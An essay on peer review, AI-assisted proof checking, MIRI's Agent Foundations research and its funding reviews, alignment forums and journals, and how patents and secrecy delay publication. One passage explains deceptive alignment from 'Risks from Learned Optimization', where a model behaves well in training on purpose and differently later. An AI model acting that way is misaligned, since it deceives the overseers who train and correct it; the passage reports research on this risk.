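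In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that results may arrive faster than people can absorb them. He expects this surplus of proofs to make it more important for mathematicians to decide which results matter and how to present them. A journal that accepted every correct theorem would no longer help readers choose what to read, so selecting for importance would become a larger part of its job.

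### Google's feedback trial at STOC 2026

Most theory papers have no formal proof, but an AI system can still look for mistakes in the ordinary text. Google tested this in late 2025 with authors preparing submissions to STOC 2026. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered comments, normally within 48 hours, to authors who opted in and uploaded a full paper by 1 November. The conference's reviewers would not see the comments. The organisers warned that the tool lacked knowledge of each specialty's standard results and might wrongly flag steps that relied on them.

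Google later named the system the Paper Assistant Tool. It uses Gemini models to look for errors such as wrong calculations, misused inequalities and gaps in an argument. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, report that more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment had been opted in. This figure may overstate interest among all STOC authors, because some probably uploaded a paper early just to get the feedback.

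A broader version followed at ICML 2026. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) compares the two surveys of authors.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the paper became clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
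| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Had a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

One STOC author had missed what they called an "embarrassingly simple bug" for months, and had to rewrite or add seven or eight pages to fix it. Jayaram and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check the proofs in STOC submissions in full, so many of these errors would probably have gone unnoticed. They suggest ICML's rate was higher because papers there may be less rigorous.

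Google built the tool and reported the results, and authors chose whether to answer the survey. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report 869 replies for about 4,500 ICML papers and clarify that the 35.4% refers to papers containing theory. Even if no paper outside the survey had a serious gap, the rate would be about 7%, assuming respondents wrote theory as often as other authors. The post also reports that 73.3% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, well below the figure in the table, and does not explain the difference.

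Jayaram and colleagues also tested the tool on 26 published papers with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs. It found 26 of the errors, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16. But the tool sometimes rejects valid arguments. NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered it to their authors too.

### Theorems about real AI systems

Proof checkers could help AI conferences most by verifying proofs in the long appendices that reviewers do not have to read. They would also make assumptions easier to find, because a formal theorem has to state every condition that its proof uses. A referee could read those conditions and spend the time saved on checking whether they hold.

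Theorems in applied AI often guarantee less than the papers' wording suggests. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an image classifier will keep its answer if no pixel changes by more than 1%. A proof checker can confirm this for a precisely defined classifier. But a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by much more than 1%, so the theorem does not apply. An abstract that calls the classifier "provably secure" is misleading even if the proof is correct, because readers may assume that "secure" covers such attacks.

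A formal proof of AMSGrad's corrected theorem would not show that the method trains neural networks well, since the theorem assumes convex losses. Researchers have to test that separately, by measuring whether the assumptions roughly hold during training or whether the predicted behaviour appears when they do not. Referees of applied theory will still need to know how real systems behave, and readers should give more weight to their judgment of this than to their assurance that the algebra is right.

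## Alignment research published outside journals and conferences

A conference can usually find reviewers who know a paper's field, but some alignment research belongs to no established field, so few people can judge both its mathematics and its purpose. The best-documented example is the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

### What MIRI studied

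MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly wrote and spoke about the risks of machines more intelligent than people. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. In its Agent Foundations programme, it studied how an ideal AI system should reason and make decisions, even if doing so would take far more computing power than anyone has.

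One problem was logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, although the definition of π fixes it. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what they know, so it assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that this digit is 7. A reasoner with limited time needs a rule that gives about 1/10 and also works for less simple questions, such as what a long-running program will output. Another problem was how an AI system could trust a new version of itself. It might require a proof that the new version is safe, but Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

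Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit the established methods and subfields of computer science, because it expected to make more difference by working on them. This also made its papers hard to publish. A specialist in machine learning would ask whether an algorithm was fast enough to use, while MIRI often wanted to know only whether any algorithm could do the job.

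### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now known as Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much to give MIRI. Its staff had found MIRI's research hard to assess, so they organised their own review of five results from the previous 18 months. MIRI chose the results and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured those by its newer staff.

The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy also used four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, two of whom reviewed each paper. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours studying how MIRI's research related to AI safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss what they had read.

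Open Philanthropy asked external reviewers whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. It asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's programme and whether more such results would reduce the risks from AI.

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated the chance that external reviewers would consider each paper good.

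| Paper | Status in 2016 | Soares's forecast of "good" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Published at a conference | 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Preprint | 20% | Theorems seemed correct, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Preprint | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, and a result that was easy to obtain |
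| *Optimal Predictors* | Unpublished draft | 25% | Very mixed |

The fifth result, on "logical induction", existed only as a talk, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard the talk and reviewed the result, but no external reviewer did. MIRI considered this result more impressive than its older work, so the external reviewers may not have seen MIRI's best evidence.

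The only paper that had already passed peer review also did best in Open Philanthropy's review. It describes a program that lets a proof checker reason about proofs in a system much like its own. According to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Soares had thought the paper less likely to get a good verdict than two of the unpublished ones.

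A careful external reviewer found several problems in the main proof of the paper on unbounded delays, which is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, so that feedback arrives later and later. One step applied a bound on the chance that a random sum exceeds a fixed number to a number that was itself random. The bound can be far wrong in that case. For example, a sum might reach some fixed number only 5% of the time, but if the number is replaced by the sum itself, the sum always reaches it.

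The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares, who had expected no serious technical flaws, conceded that it was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications that answered two of the objections. When the reviewer asked why the authors had not tried a simpler standard method, Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to show that this method fails.

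The two external reviewers of this paper disagreed about how hard the result was. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce it, and a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Neither thought it important for reasoning with limited computation. Soares agreed that the paper was not very compelling on its own, but said combining it with *Inductive Coherence* had led to the result on logical induction.

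### How the funder used the reviews

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, with less confidence, that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce AI risk relative to other research it might fund. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought the research especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so this doubt looks more reasonable now than it did in 2016.

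MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, unless they spent far more time discussing the work than they had. If that was true, an unimpressed review should barely change a reader's opinion of MIRI's progress. But any group with an unusual programme could make the same defence, and more discussion would not have fixed the gaps in the proof.

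Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, and gave it $500,000 instead. Its reasons for making the smaller grant included doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The reviews therefore affected the size of the grant but did not settle whether MIRI deserved one.

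### Logical induction and a second grant

MIRI released *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, as a preprint in September 2016. The paper treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market for mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

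This condition forces the prices to reflect patterns in the claims before they are proved. If shares in claims that a late digit of π is 7 kept selling for 30 cents, a trader could keep profiting by selling them, because only about a tenth would pay out. The method must therefore bring these prices close to 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. It is far too slow for practical use, but it gives one definition of good reasoning about facts the reasoner has not had time to prove. A shorter version of the paper appeared at a specialist conference in 2017.

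In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The second was that it had made more grants in the field, and worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

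Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. The new review mainly strengthened the case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Such a chance can justify a grant even if the research will probably fail. A favourable review is weaker evidence if a funder consults many experts before finding an enthusiast, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many people had read the paper on its behalf.

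### Functional decision theory

MIRI also developed functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Suppose two exact copies of a program must each either cooperate with or betray the other. Both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, but each gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Under causal decision theory, a leading academic theory, each copy should betray the other because its choice cannot cause the other's. Under functional decision theory, each should cooperate because two copies of the same procedure must make the same choice.

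*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, was published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. It concentrates on a puzzle in which Death predicts whether a person will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. Someone in Damascus who reasons causally has reason to change their mind whichever city they choose, because their choice suggests that Death is waiting there. Functional decision theory recommends staying in Damascus, since Death will predict either choice correctly and leaving costs money.

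Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, defended the theory at greater length in *Functional Decision Theory*, a 2017 preprint. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal. He recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended letting Soares and Yudkowsky resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. A reader who knew only that the paper was rejected would get a harsher impression of it than the referee's recommendation gives.

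Schwarz published his criticisms of the paper on functional decision theory because its authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers had not taken up the theory. He thought the paper made a significant point, but he faulted its clarity, its treatment of earlier work and its arguments. He also argued that the theory was wrong. In one of his examples, a person knows that having a child would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the person would probably not exist. The theory therefore recommends having the child, although the person already exists and will only suffer for it.

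Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, disputed Schwarz's criticism. One reader, replying to the copy posted there, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, declined to post a comment on Schwarz's blog because of "his confusion about the theory". Another later answered his claims one by one. A journal editor would normally have required the authors to answer the referee, but on the forum anyone could answer, and nobody had to decide whether the answers were good enough.

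The philosopher Will MacAskill also criticised the theory in a LessWrong post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He said he wanted to help explain why academic decision theorists disagreed with people on the forum. He apologised that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper and said he was unlikely to have time for the comments. Readers therefore saw an academic's objections that might otherwise have stayed private, but they did not get a sustained exchange with him.

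Schwarz's report is more useful for judging the theory than the decision to publish or the decision to reject, because a reader can take an example such as the one about having a child and judge whether the theory's advice is acceptable. The rejection doesn't settle whether the theory is right, and neither does the published paper, since philosophy journals publish good arguments for incompatible positions.

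### An influential preprint

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, appeared in 2019 as a preprint and a series of forum posts. It points out that training selects an AI model for how it behaves, not for what it is trying to achieve. A model might therefore learn a goal of its own that leads to good behaviour during training but different behaviour later. If the model understood that it was in training, it might even behave well on purpose until training ended. Hubinger and his colleagues called this deceptive alignment.

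The preprint gave researchers much of the vocabulary they now use for failures in which a model learns an unintended goal. Parts of the idea later appeared in peer-reviewed work, including experiments presented at ICML 2022 on game-playing agents that had learned the wrong goal. These experiments are better evidence than the preprint that this can happen, because the preprint contained arguments but no experiments.

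*Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Logical Induction* show that important alignment work can appear without peer review, and Open Philanthropy's reviews show that an unreviewed proof can have serious gaps. These cases, like the famous rejections from NeurIPS and ICLR, are too selective a sample to show how common either outcome is. To estimate how common they are, experts would have to check a random sample of alignment preprints and forum posts and compare it with a random sample of conference papers on similar subjects.

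### Forum comments as review

Alignment researchers often publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site with restricted membership. The main argument for doing so is speed. Researchers can receive comments on a post within hours and correct it immediately, while a conference takes months. A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong also argued that experts mostly discuss journal articles in private, whereas forum readers can see the discussion of a post and learn from it.

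Forum readers are also more likely to know why a problem matters for alignment. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an early proposal on the Alignment Forum, predicted that conference reviewers would give useful comments but would mostly consider a paper's short-term relevance to machine learning. Some researchers add that preparing a conference paper takes much of the time they could spend on research. One commenter on the proposal, who had published in a specialised health security journal, doubted that a new journal's reviews would be better than the informal feedback available in AI safety.

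According to the proposal, however, forum posts rarely receive comments as detailed as a peer review. Researchers often give their most careful feedback in private documents before a post appears. Other readers cannot see those comments and may see only a line thanking the people who made them. A long list of thanks is weak evidence of quality, since it does not show whether those people checked the argument or agreed with it.

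Academic philosophers who criticise this style of publishing object instead that nobody selects the commenters for their expertise, and that no independent editor can demand changes or refuse publication. A researcher in AI safety has also argued that many forum readers share assumptions that outsiders have never examined, so a claim can become accepted because people keep calling it worth investigating. The public explanation of why most academic decision theorists rejected functional decision theory came from two outsiders, Schwarz and MacAskill.

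Both sides are partly right, because commenters on the forum often discuss whether a line of research is worth pursuing but much less often examine its methods or proofs in detail. A post with many approving comments has probably interested people who know the subject, but the comments are little evidence that anyone has checked its calculations.

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* suggested adding reviews to the Alignment Forum. Volunteers would sign up as reviewers, and authors would spend tokens to request a review. In 2021 a small group tried a simpler version, publishing long, structured reviews of a few chosen posts. The trial was too small to show whether such reviews caught more errors than ordinary comments, and it did not become a regular service.

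LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which users nominate older posts, write assessments and vote. Some alignment researchers doubted that the review would improve their field much, because reviewers might miss the same problems as authors or repeat old disagreements about which research matters. One researcher who regularly gave authors private feedback estimated that writing public feedback would take perhaps ten times as much work, because it has to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds.

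### The Alignment Journal

The proposal for a journal met strong objections at first. One commenter estimated that only about two excellent alignment papers a year failed to get into leading AI venues, and suggested waiting to start a journal until that number exceeded 20. A new journal with little prestige might also harm a paper's reputation. Another commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss work because it appeared in a little-known journal on artificial general intelligence.

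In early 2026 a group of researchers announced the Alignment Journal, which is meant for work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference. It will begin with conceptual and theoretical research on alignment, such as theories of agents, safety proofs and methods for supervising very capable systems. Experimental papers that inform this work qualify, but the journal does not yet plan to publish replications. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

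The journal plans to pay reviewers, typically $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under its example scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. The scheme gives reviewers a reason to read carefully that most AI conferences do not offer, but it also gives editors power over reviewers' pay.

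For each accepted paper, a reviewer will earn an extra $300 for writing a second abstract that describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors will not know who their reviewers are until the decision, after which the journal will normally name the reviewers of accepted papers. If the journal rejects a paper, the authors can ask it to publish the discussion, but the reviewers stay anonymous.

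The organisers first tried reviewer abstracts on papers from a 2025 alignment conference called ODYSSEY. One, by the former MIRI researcher Abram Demski, was about a theory related to functional decision theory. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote in its reviewer abstract that the main contribution was a clearer account of a concept, that the theorems relied on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed.

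Authors may still withdraw a paper if they cannot agree with the journal on the wording of the reviewer abstract, and editors plan to look for compromises, so some criticism may soften before publication. The journal also intends to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, which could help with the problem of shared assumptions if enough accept.

When the organisers described these plans in early 2026, they had funding for a year and expected to take the first submissions in April at the earliest. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. They had not settled the acceptance rate or criteria, so readers could not yet infer much about a paper from the journal's name alone.

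### MIRI's policy of not disclosing results

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from publication. Previously, researchers had published by default and held back a result only if they saw a reason to.

MIRI withheld results because it was concerned about safety. It was looking for a clearer understanding of how intelligent systems work, which might help other people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The policy also let researchers develop ideas without having to consider the risks of publishing each one. MIRI had no product to protect, unlike companies that may use similar rules for commercial reasons.

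The policy made MIRI even harder to assess. In 2016 Open Philanthropy could at least send four papers to outside experts, one of whom found the gaps in a proof. For the private research, donors had to rely mainly on MIRI's reputation and its own account of its progress. In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research begun under this policy had largely failed to meet its hopes. The admission is more credible because it went against MIRI's interest in raising money, but outsiders still could not examine most of the work or learn from its mistakes.

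## Why intellectual property leads researchers to delay or withhold work

MIRI kept results private because it thought they might be dangerous. Companies and universities more often hold back research to protect its commercial value, mainly through patents and trade secrets. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for a public description of how it works. Seeking one usually delays a paper. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which can prevent a paper from ever appearing.

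### Patents and the date of publication

Inventors can patent only what is new. In most countries, an invention no longer counts as new if the public could read or hear about it before the inventor applied for a patent, even through the inventor's own paper, preprint, poster or talk. A researcher in Europe who describes an invention in a preprint on Monday and applies for a patent on it on Tuesday usually can't get one.

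The European Patent Office (EPO) excuses disclosure before filing in only two situations, under *Article 55 Non-prejudicial disclosures*, and only if it happened in the six months before filing. The first is when somebody revealed the invention in "evident abuse" of the inventor, for example by breaking a promise of confidentiality. The second is when the inventor displayed it at an officially recognised international exhibition, which an AI conference is not. In *University Patents* (EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal, 2000), a patent owner had lost some claims because of a presentation given before its first application. The EPO's opposition division rejected the abuse exception because the presentation took place more than six months before the European filing.

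The United States gives inventors a one-year grace period to file after publishing, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office. But that publication would still block a European patent, so anyone who wants both has to file before publishing.

A researcher can publish the day after filing a patent application. Google filed its first application on the transformer in May 2017, about three weeks before it posted the paper. Longer delays come from deciding whether an invention is worth patenting and from drafting the application. Sending a paper to a confidential reviewer does not normally count as publication, but ICLR posts submissions for anyone to read during review, so researchers submitting there need to file earlier than those submitting to NeurIPS.

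The EPO asked organisations that had filed European applications between 2018 and 2020 how often this rule caused trouble. The table gives results from *The European patent system and the grace period* (EPO, 2022) as shares of each group's applications.

| Applicants | Had to postpone a disclosure | Could not file because of an earlier disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| European universities | 12.1% | 7.8% |
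| Small and medium European companies | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| Other European companies | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| US companies | 4.1% | 7.2% |

US companies lost more applications than they saved by waiting, perhaps because they were used to a grace period at home. European universities missed a chance to develop or sell the invention in 71% of their lost applications. These figures suggest that patents delay a minority of papers, even at universities. However, the survey covered only organisations that apply for patents, and it counted inventions rather than papers, so it cannot show how many papers a research group held back. Franzoni and Scellato (2010), in *The grace period in international patent law*, compared how long European academic inventors waited to publish and concluded that a grace period speeds up publication.

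Researchers have to decide whether to file for a patent before anyone knows what the invention is worth. In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein sent *Nature* a paper on how to make large quantities of a single antibody, and asked their funder, Britain's Medical Research Council, about a patent. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, recount that the council refused because it found it "difficult for us to identify any immediate practical applications". Such antibodies later became a major class of drugs. Cases like this give institutions a reason to delay every promising paper until a patent lawyer has read it.

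### Trade secrets and contracts

Under §1839 of the United States Code (2021), a trade secret can be almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information, including methods, formulas and code. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot easily find it out. Publishing a paper that fully explains the information ends the protection, with no grace period.

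Trade secret law forbids others to obtain a company's secret by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, but allows them to work it out from the product or discover it independently. Because a careless disclosure cannot be undone, a company has a reason to make secrecy the default and to require approval for every paper, even before it knows which results are valuable. It can also publish only part of a result, for instance by describing a model's design but leaving out the training data.

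An employment contract usually lets a company decide whether its staff may publish their work. When a company funds university research, the contract often lets the company read the paper first and delay submission while it applies for a patent. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* reports that university policies often support such delays, because the university may also want a patent. *Why reporting requires more than findings* defends the delays, arguing that researchers can also use the time to confirm an early result and document it properly, which may improve the paper.

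A contract can even restrict publication by scientists who had no part in the original research, which may already be public. In 1984 Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart of Harvard described a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer, and in 1988 the university received a patent on it. DuPont held the exclusive licence. Murray and Stern report that DuPont demanded rights over later discoveries made with the mouse and the right to review papers by scientists who used it.

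### Why AI training methods are hard to protect with patents

Inventors cannot patent mathematics or abstract ideas, and a training algorithm on paper looks like mathematics. They can patent a technical use of an algorithm, but the boundary between an abstract idea and a technical use is unclear. According to Fenwick's *USPTO Guidance Expands High-Tech Patent Eligibility*, the US patent office rejected growing numbers of software patent applications as abstract over a decade, including some on machine learning.

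The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) became more lenient towards AI inventions after *Ex parte Desjardins*. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training a model on new tasks without making it worse at old ones. As Lyon describes in *USPTO reaffirms patent eligibility for AI innovations*, a panel of the office's judges rejected the claims as abstract mathematics, but a higher panel overturned that rejection in September 2025. The USPTO then added the decision to its instructions for examiners. By February 2026 the office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026). In *USPTO's new subject matter eligibility guidance and best practices*, the law firm Haynes Boone (2026) still advises applicants to follow the appeal courts' earlier decisions, which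 the patent office cannot overrule.

Even a valid patent on a training method is hard to enforce. A drug company can buy a rival's pill and analyse it for infringement, but a rival's training run happens inside its own data centre, and the finished model may carry no trace of the method that produced it. Patent offices also normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so the inventor would reveal the method to rivals without being able to tell who was using it. *Desjardins* does not solve this problem.

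Secrecy has weaknesses too, because employees change jobs and rivals may find the same method themselves. It works best for details that rivals cannot infer from the product, such as how a company filters its data or schedules a long training run. Outsiders would need many of these details to check the company's results.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

A researcher who doesn't want to exploit an idea themselves may find it hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it.

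Suppose a start-up has a method that would save a large AI company $10 million. The company hears many such claims, and only one in five is true, so it would pay at most $2 million for a description it has not read. A founder whose method works may refuse that price, while a founder whose method is worthless will gladly accept. If all the founders with working methods refuse, the company should offer nothing. But if the founder explains the method first, the company can use it for free.

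An enforceable patent lets its owner show an idea to buyers and still charge for it. Patents can therefore bring out knowledge that would otherwise have stayed secret, as Murray and Stern note. A confidentiality agreement can also help, but large companies are often reluctant to sign one, since their own staff may already be working on something similar. A start-up could instead demonstrate its method without explaining it, perhaps by training a small model for the buyer. The buyer would know that the method worked once, but not why it worked or whether it would work on a larger model.

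Readers of AI research are often like buyers who have to judge a product from a demonstration. When a report gives a model's impressive scores but leaves out how the company trained it, they have to decide how far to trust it. Peer review could help if a few experts read the full method in confidence. But the people best qualified to review a new training method often work for competitors. Conferences also publish the papers they accept, so a company that wants the credit of an acceptance has to reveal its secret.

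### One invention and three choices

In an invented example, a company has found a way to train models with less computing power and can keep it secret, publish it or patent it. The lead is worth $4 million a year as long as rivals don't have the method. A paper would be worth $3 million to the company, mainly because it would attract good researchers. A patent would cost $0.2 million and, if the company could enforce it, bring in $12 million in licence fees.

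If the company publishes now, rivals copy the method at once and it gains only $3 million. If it files a patent before publishing, it gains the same $3 million, but the patent costs $0.2 million and, with a 10% chance of being enforced, earns an expected $1.2 million. The expected total is $4.0 million. If the company keeps the method secret and there is a 50% chance at the end of each year that the secret gets out, its lead lasts two years on average and is worth $8 million.

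The company would choose differently for a drug with the same values, because it might have a 60% chance of enforcing the patent and rivals could analyse the drug within a year.

| Choice | Training method | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| File a patent, then publish | $4.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Keep secret | $8.0 million | $4.0 million |

The company would keep the training method secret and patent the drug. Filing for a patent on the method and publishing it would be better only if the chance of enforcing the patent were above 43%. Publishing the method without a patent would be better than secrecy only if the company expected its lead to last less than nine months. A university scientist who cannot use the method commercially gains nothing from the lead, so publishing is clearly the better choice, perhaps after filing for a patent.

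In this example, stronger patents would lead to more publication, the opposite of what critics of patents usually expect, because the alternative to a patent is secrecy. But for a scientist who would otherwise have published at once, a patent can only add delay.

### Fear of being scooped

Scientists without commercial interests also keep results to themselves. Many fear being scooped, meaning that another group publishes the same finding first and gets the credit. This fear affects papers differently than the protection of intellectual property does, though the two motives are easy to confuse.

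Scientists get credit only for published work, so those who fear being scooped hide unfinished work and then hurry to publish it. Marder (2017) writes in *Beyond scoops to best practices* that many scientists know of colleagues who rushed out a study before running all the necessary controls. A company protecting a trade secret is under no such pressure to publish. Fear of being scooped is therefore more likely to lower the quality of published papers, while trade secrecy keeps work from being published at all.

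A preprint puts a public date on a claim, which helps researchers show that they were first. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey of users of the biology preprint server bioRxiv in which only about 2% said they had lost a claim to priority or publication in their preferred journal because of a preprint. But *Preprints in Medicine* points out that the same public disclosure can prevent anyone from patenting the invention.

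### Surveys of delay and refusal

One of the first large surveys of withholding, published by David Blumenthal and colleagues in 1997, found that 19.8% of 2,167 life scientists at leading US research universities had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The most common reason was a patent application. Other reasons included disputes over ownership and a wish to protect their scientific lead. More than a quarter of those who had delayed said they had wanted to slow the spread of undesired results, which distorts the published record far more than waiting for a patent does.

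Other surveys asked about withholding after publication, when scientists refuse to share the data or materials behind a paper. Eric Campbell and colleagues received replies from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at 100 US universities. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47% of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for information, data or materials relating to published findings had been refused at least once in three years.

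That figure makes refusal sound more common than it was, because most scientists make several requests. Colleagues refused only about 10% of the geneticists' requests. If each request has a 10% chance of refusal, a scientist who makes six has a 47% chance of being refused at least once. Refusals still mattered for the reliability of research, since 28% of the geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published work because someone denied them access.

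Campbell told HealthDay, in *Selfish Science*, that industry funding was associated with delays in publishing but did not make scientists less willing to share with colleagues. Scientists who were themselves engaged in commercial activities refused to share more often. A further analysis of more than 1,800 scientists, led by Blumenthal, found that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data, according to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*. This analysis appears to use the same survey as Campbell's, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

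*Where excludability matters* (Walsh, Cohen and Cho, 2007) is the best attempt to separate the effects of patents from those of other obstacles. The survey covered 507 academic biomedical researchers. Of these, 414 were randomly sampled, and the other 93 worked on three proteins of great commercial interest, where patents were most likely to cause problems.

Patents hardly affected what these researchers did. Of the 381 in the random sample who answered the question, 32 believed they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent in the previous two years. Five had to delay an experiment by more than a month, four changed their approach, and none abandoned a line of research. One reason is that only 5% of the researchers regularly checked for patents, so most didn't know whether they were infringing one.

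Materials and data were harder to get. Researchers reported that other academics had failed to meet 18% of their requests, and companies 33%. Each year, unmet requests to academics led to a little over one abandoned project for every ten researchers. Refusal was more likely when the request was for a drug, and scientific competition, the cost of supplying the material and the supplier's commercial history also made it more likely. Whether the material was patented made little difference. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) likewise concludes that researchers exclude others mainly through secrecy and by not sharing materials.

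The researchers in the 2007 survey said they had left only 6% of other academics' requests unmet, a third of the rate at which they said their own requests went unmet. They may have forgotten requests they ignored, or been reluctant to admit them. Estimates based on scientists' own accounts of how much they withhold are therefore probably too low.

Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, asked 7,103 researchers in nine fields whether they revealed results before publication. More than two-thirds did, mostly to get feedback. But *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*, Georgia Tech's account of the survey, reports that fewer than 7% did so at the earliest stage of a project, and about 40% typically waited until they were sure of the result. Mathematicians were the most open, at 78%, followed by engineers at 56%, while computer scientists were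 the least open, at 43%.

In a survey of researchers, differences in beliefs about their field's norms, competition and commercial opportunities explained 70% of the variation between fields in sharing results before publication. But the survey cannot easily separate commercial motives from fear of being scooped. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* reports that the researchers who shared least were also the most worried about being scooped.

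### Citations before and after a patent

Surveys depend on memory and honesty, so Murray and Stern looked for an effect of patents in citation records. They studied 340 articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published between 1997 and 1999. The US patent office later granted patents on the discoveries in 169 of them, on average 37.5 months after the article appeared. Other scientists could therefore read about and use these discoveries for about three years before anyone had a patent on them.

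Murray and Stern compared each patented article's citation rate before and after the patent was granted. Simply comparing patented articles with unpatented ones would have been misleading, because the patented ones might have been more important from the start. Since citations also rise and fall as an article ages, Murray and Stern used the unpatented articles to estimate the change that would have happened anyway.

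After a patent was granted, the citation rate was 9% to 17% lower than expected. The gap widened over time and was larger for articles by authors at public institutions. Murray and Stern call the effect modest and are cautious about its cause.

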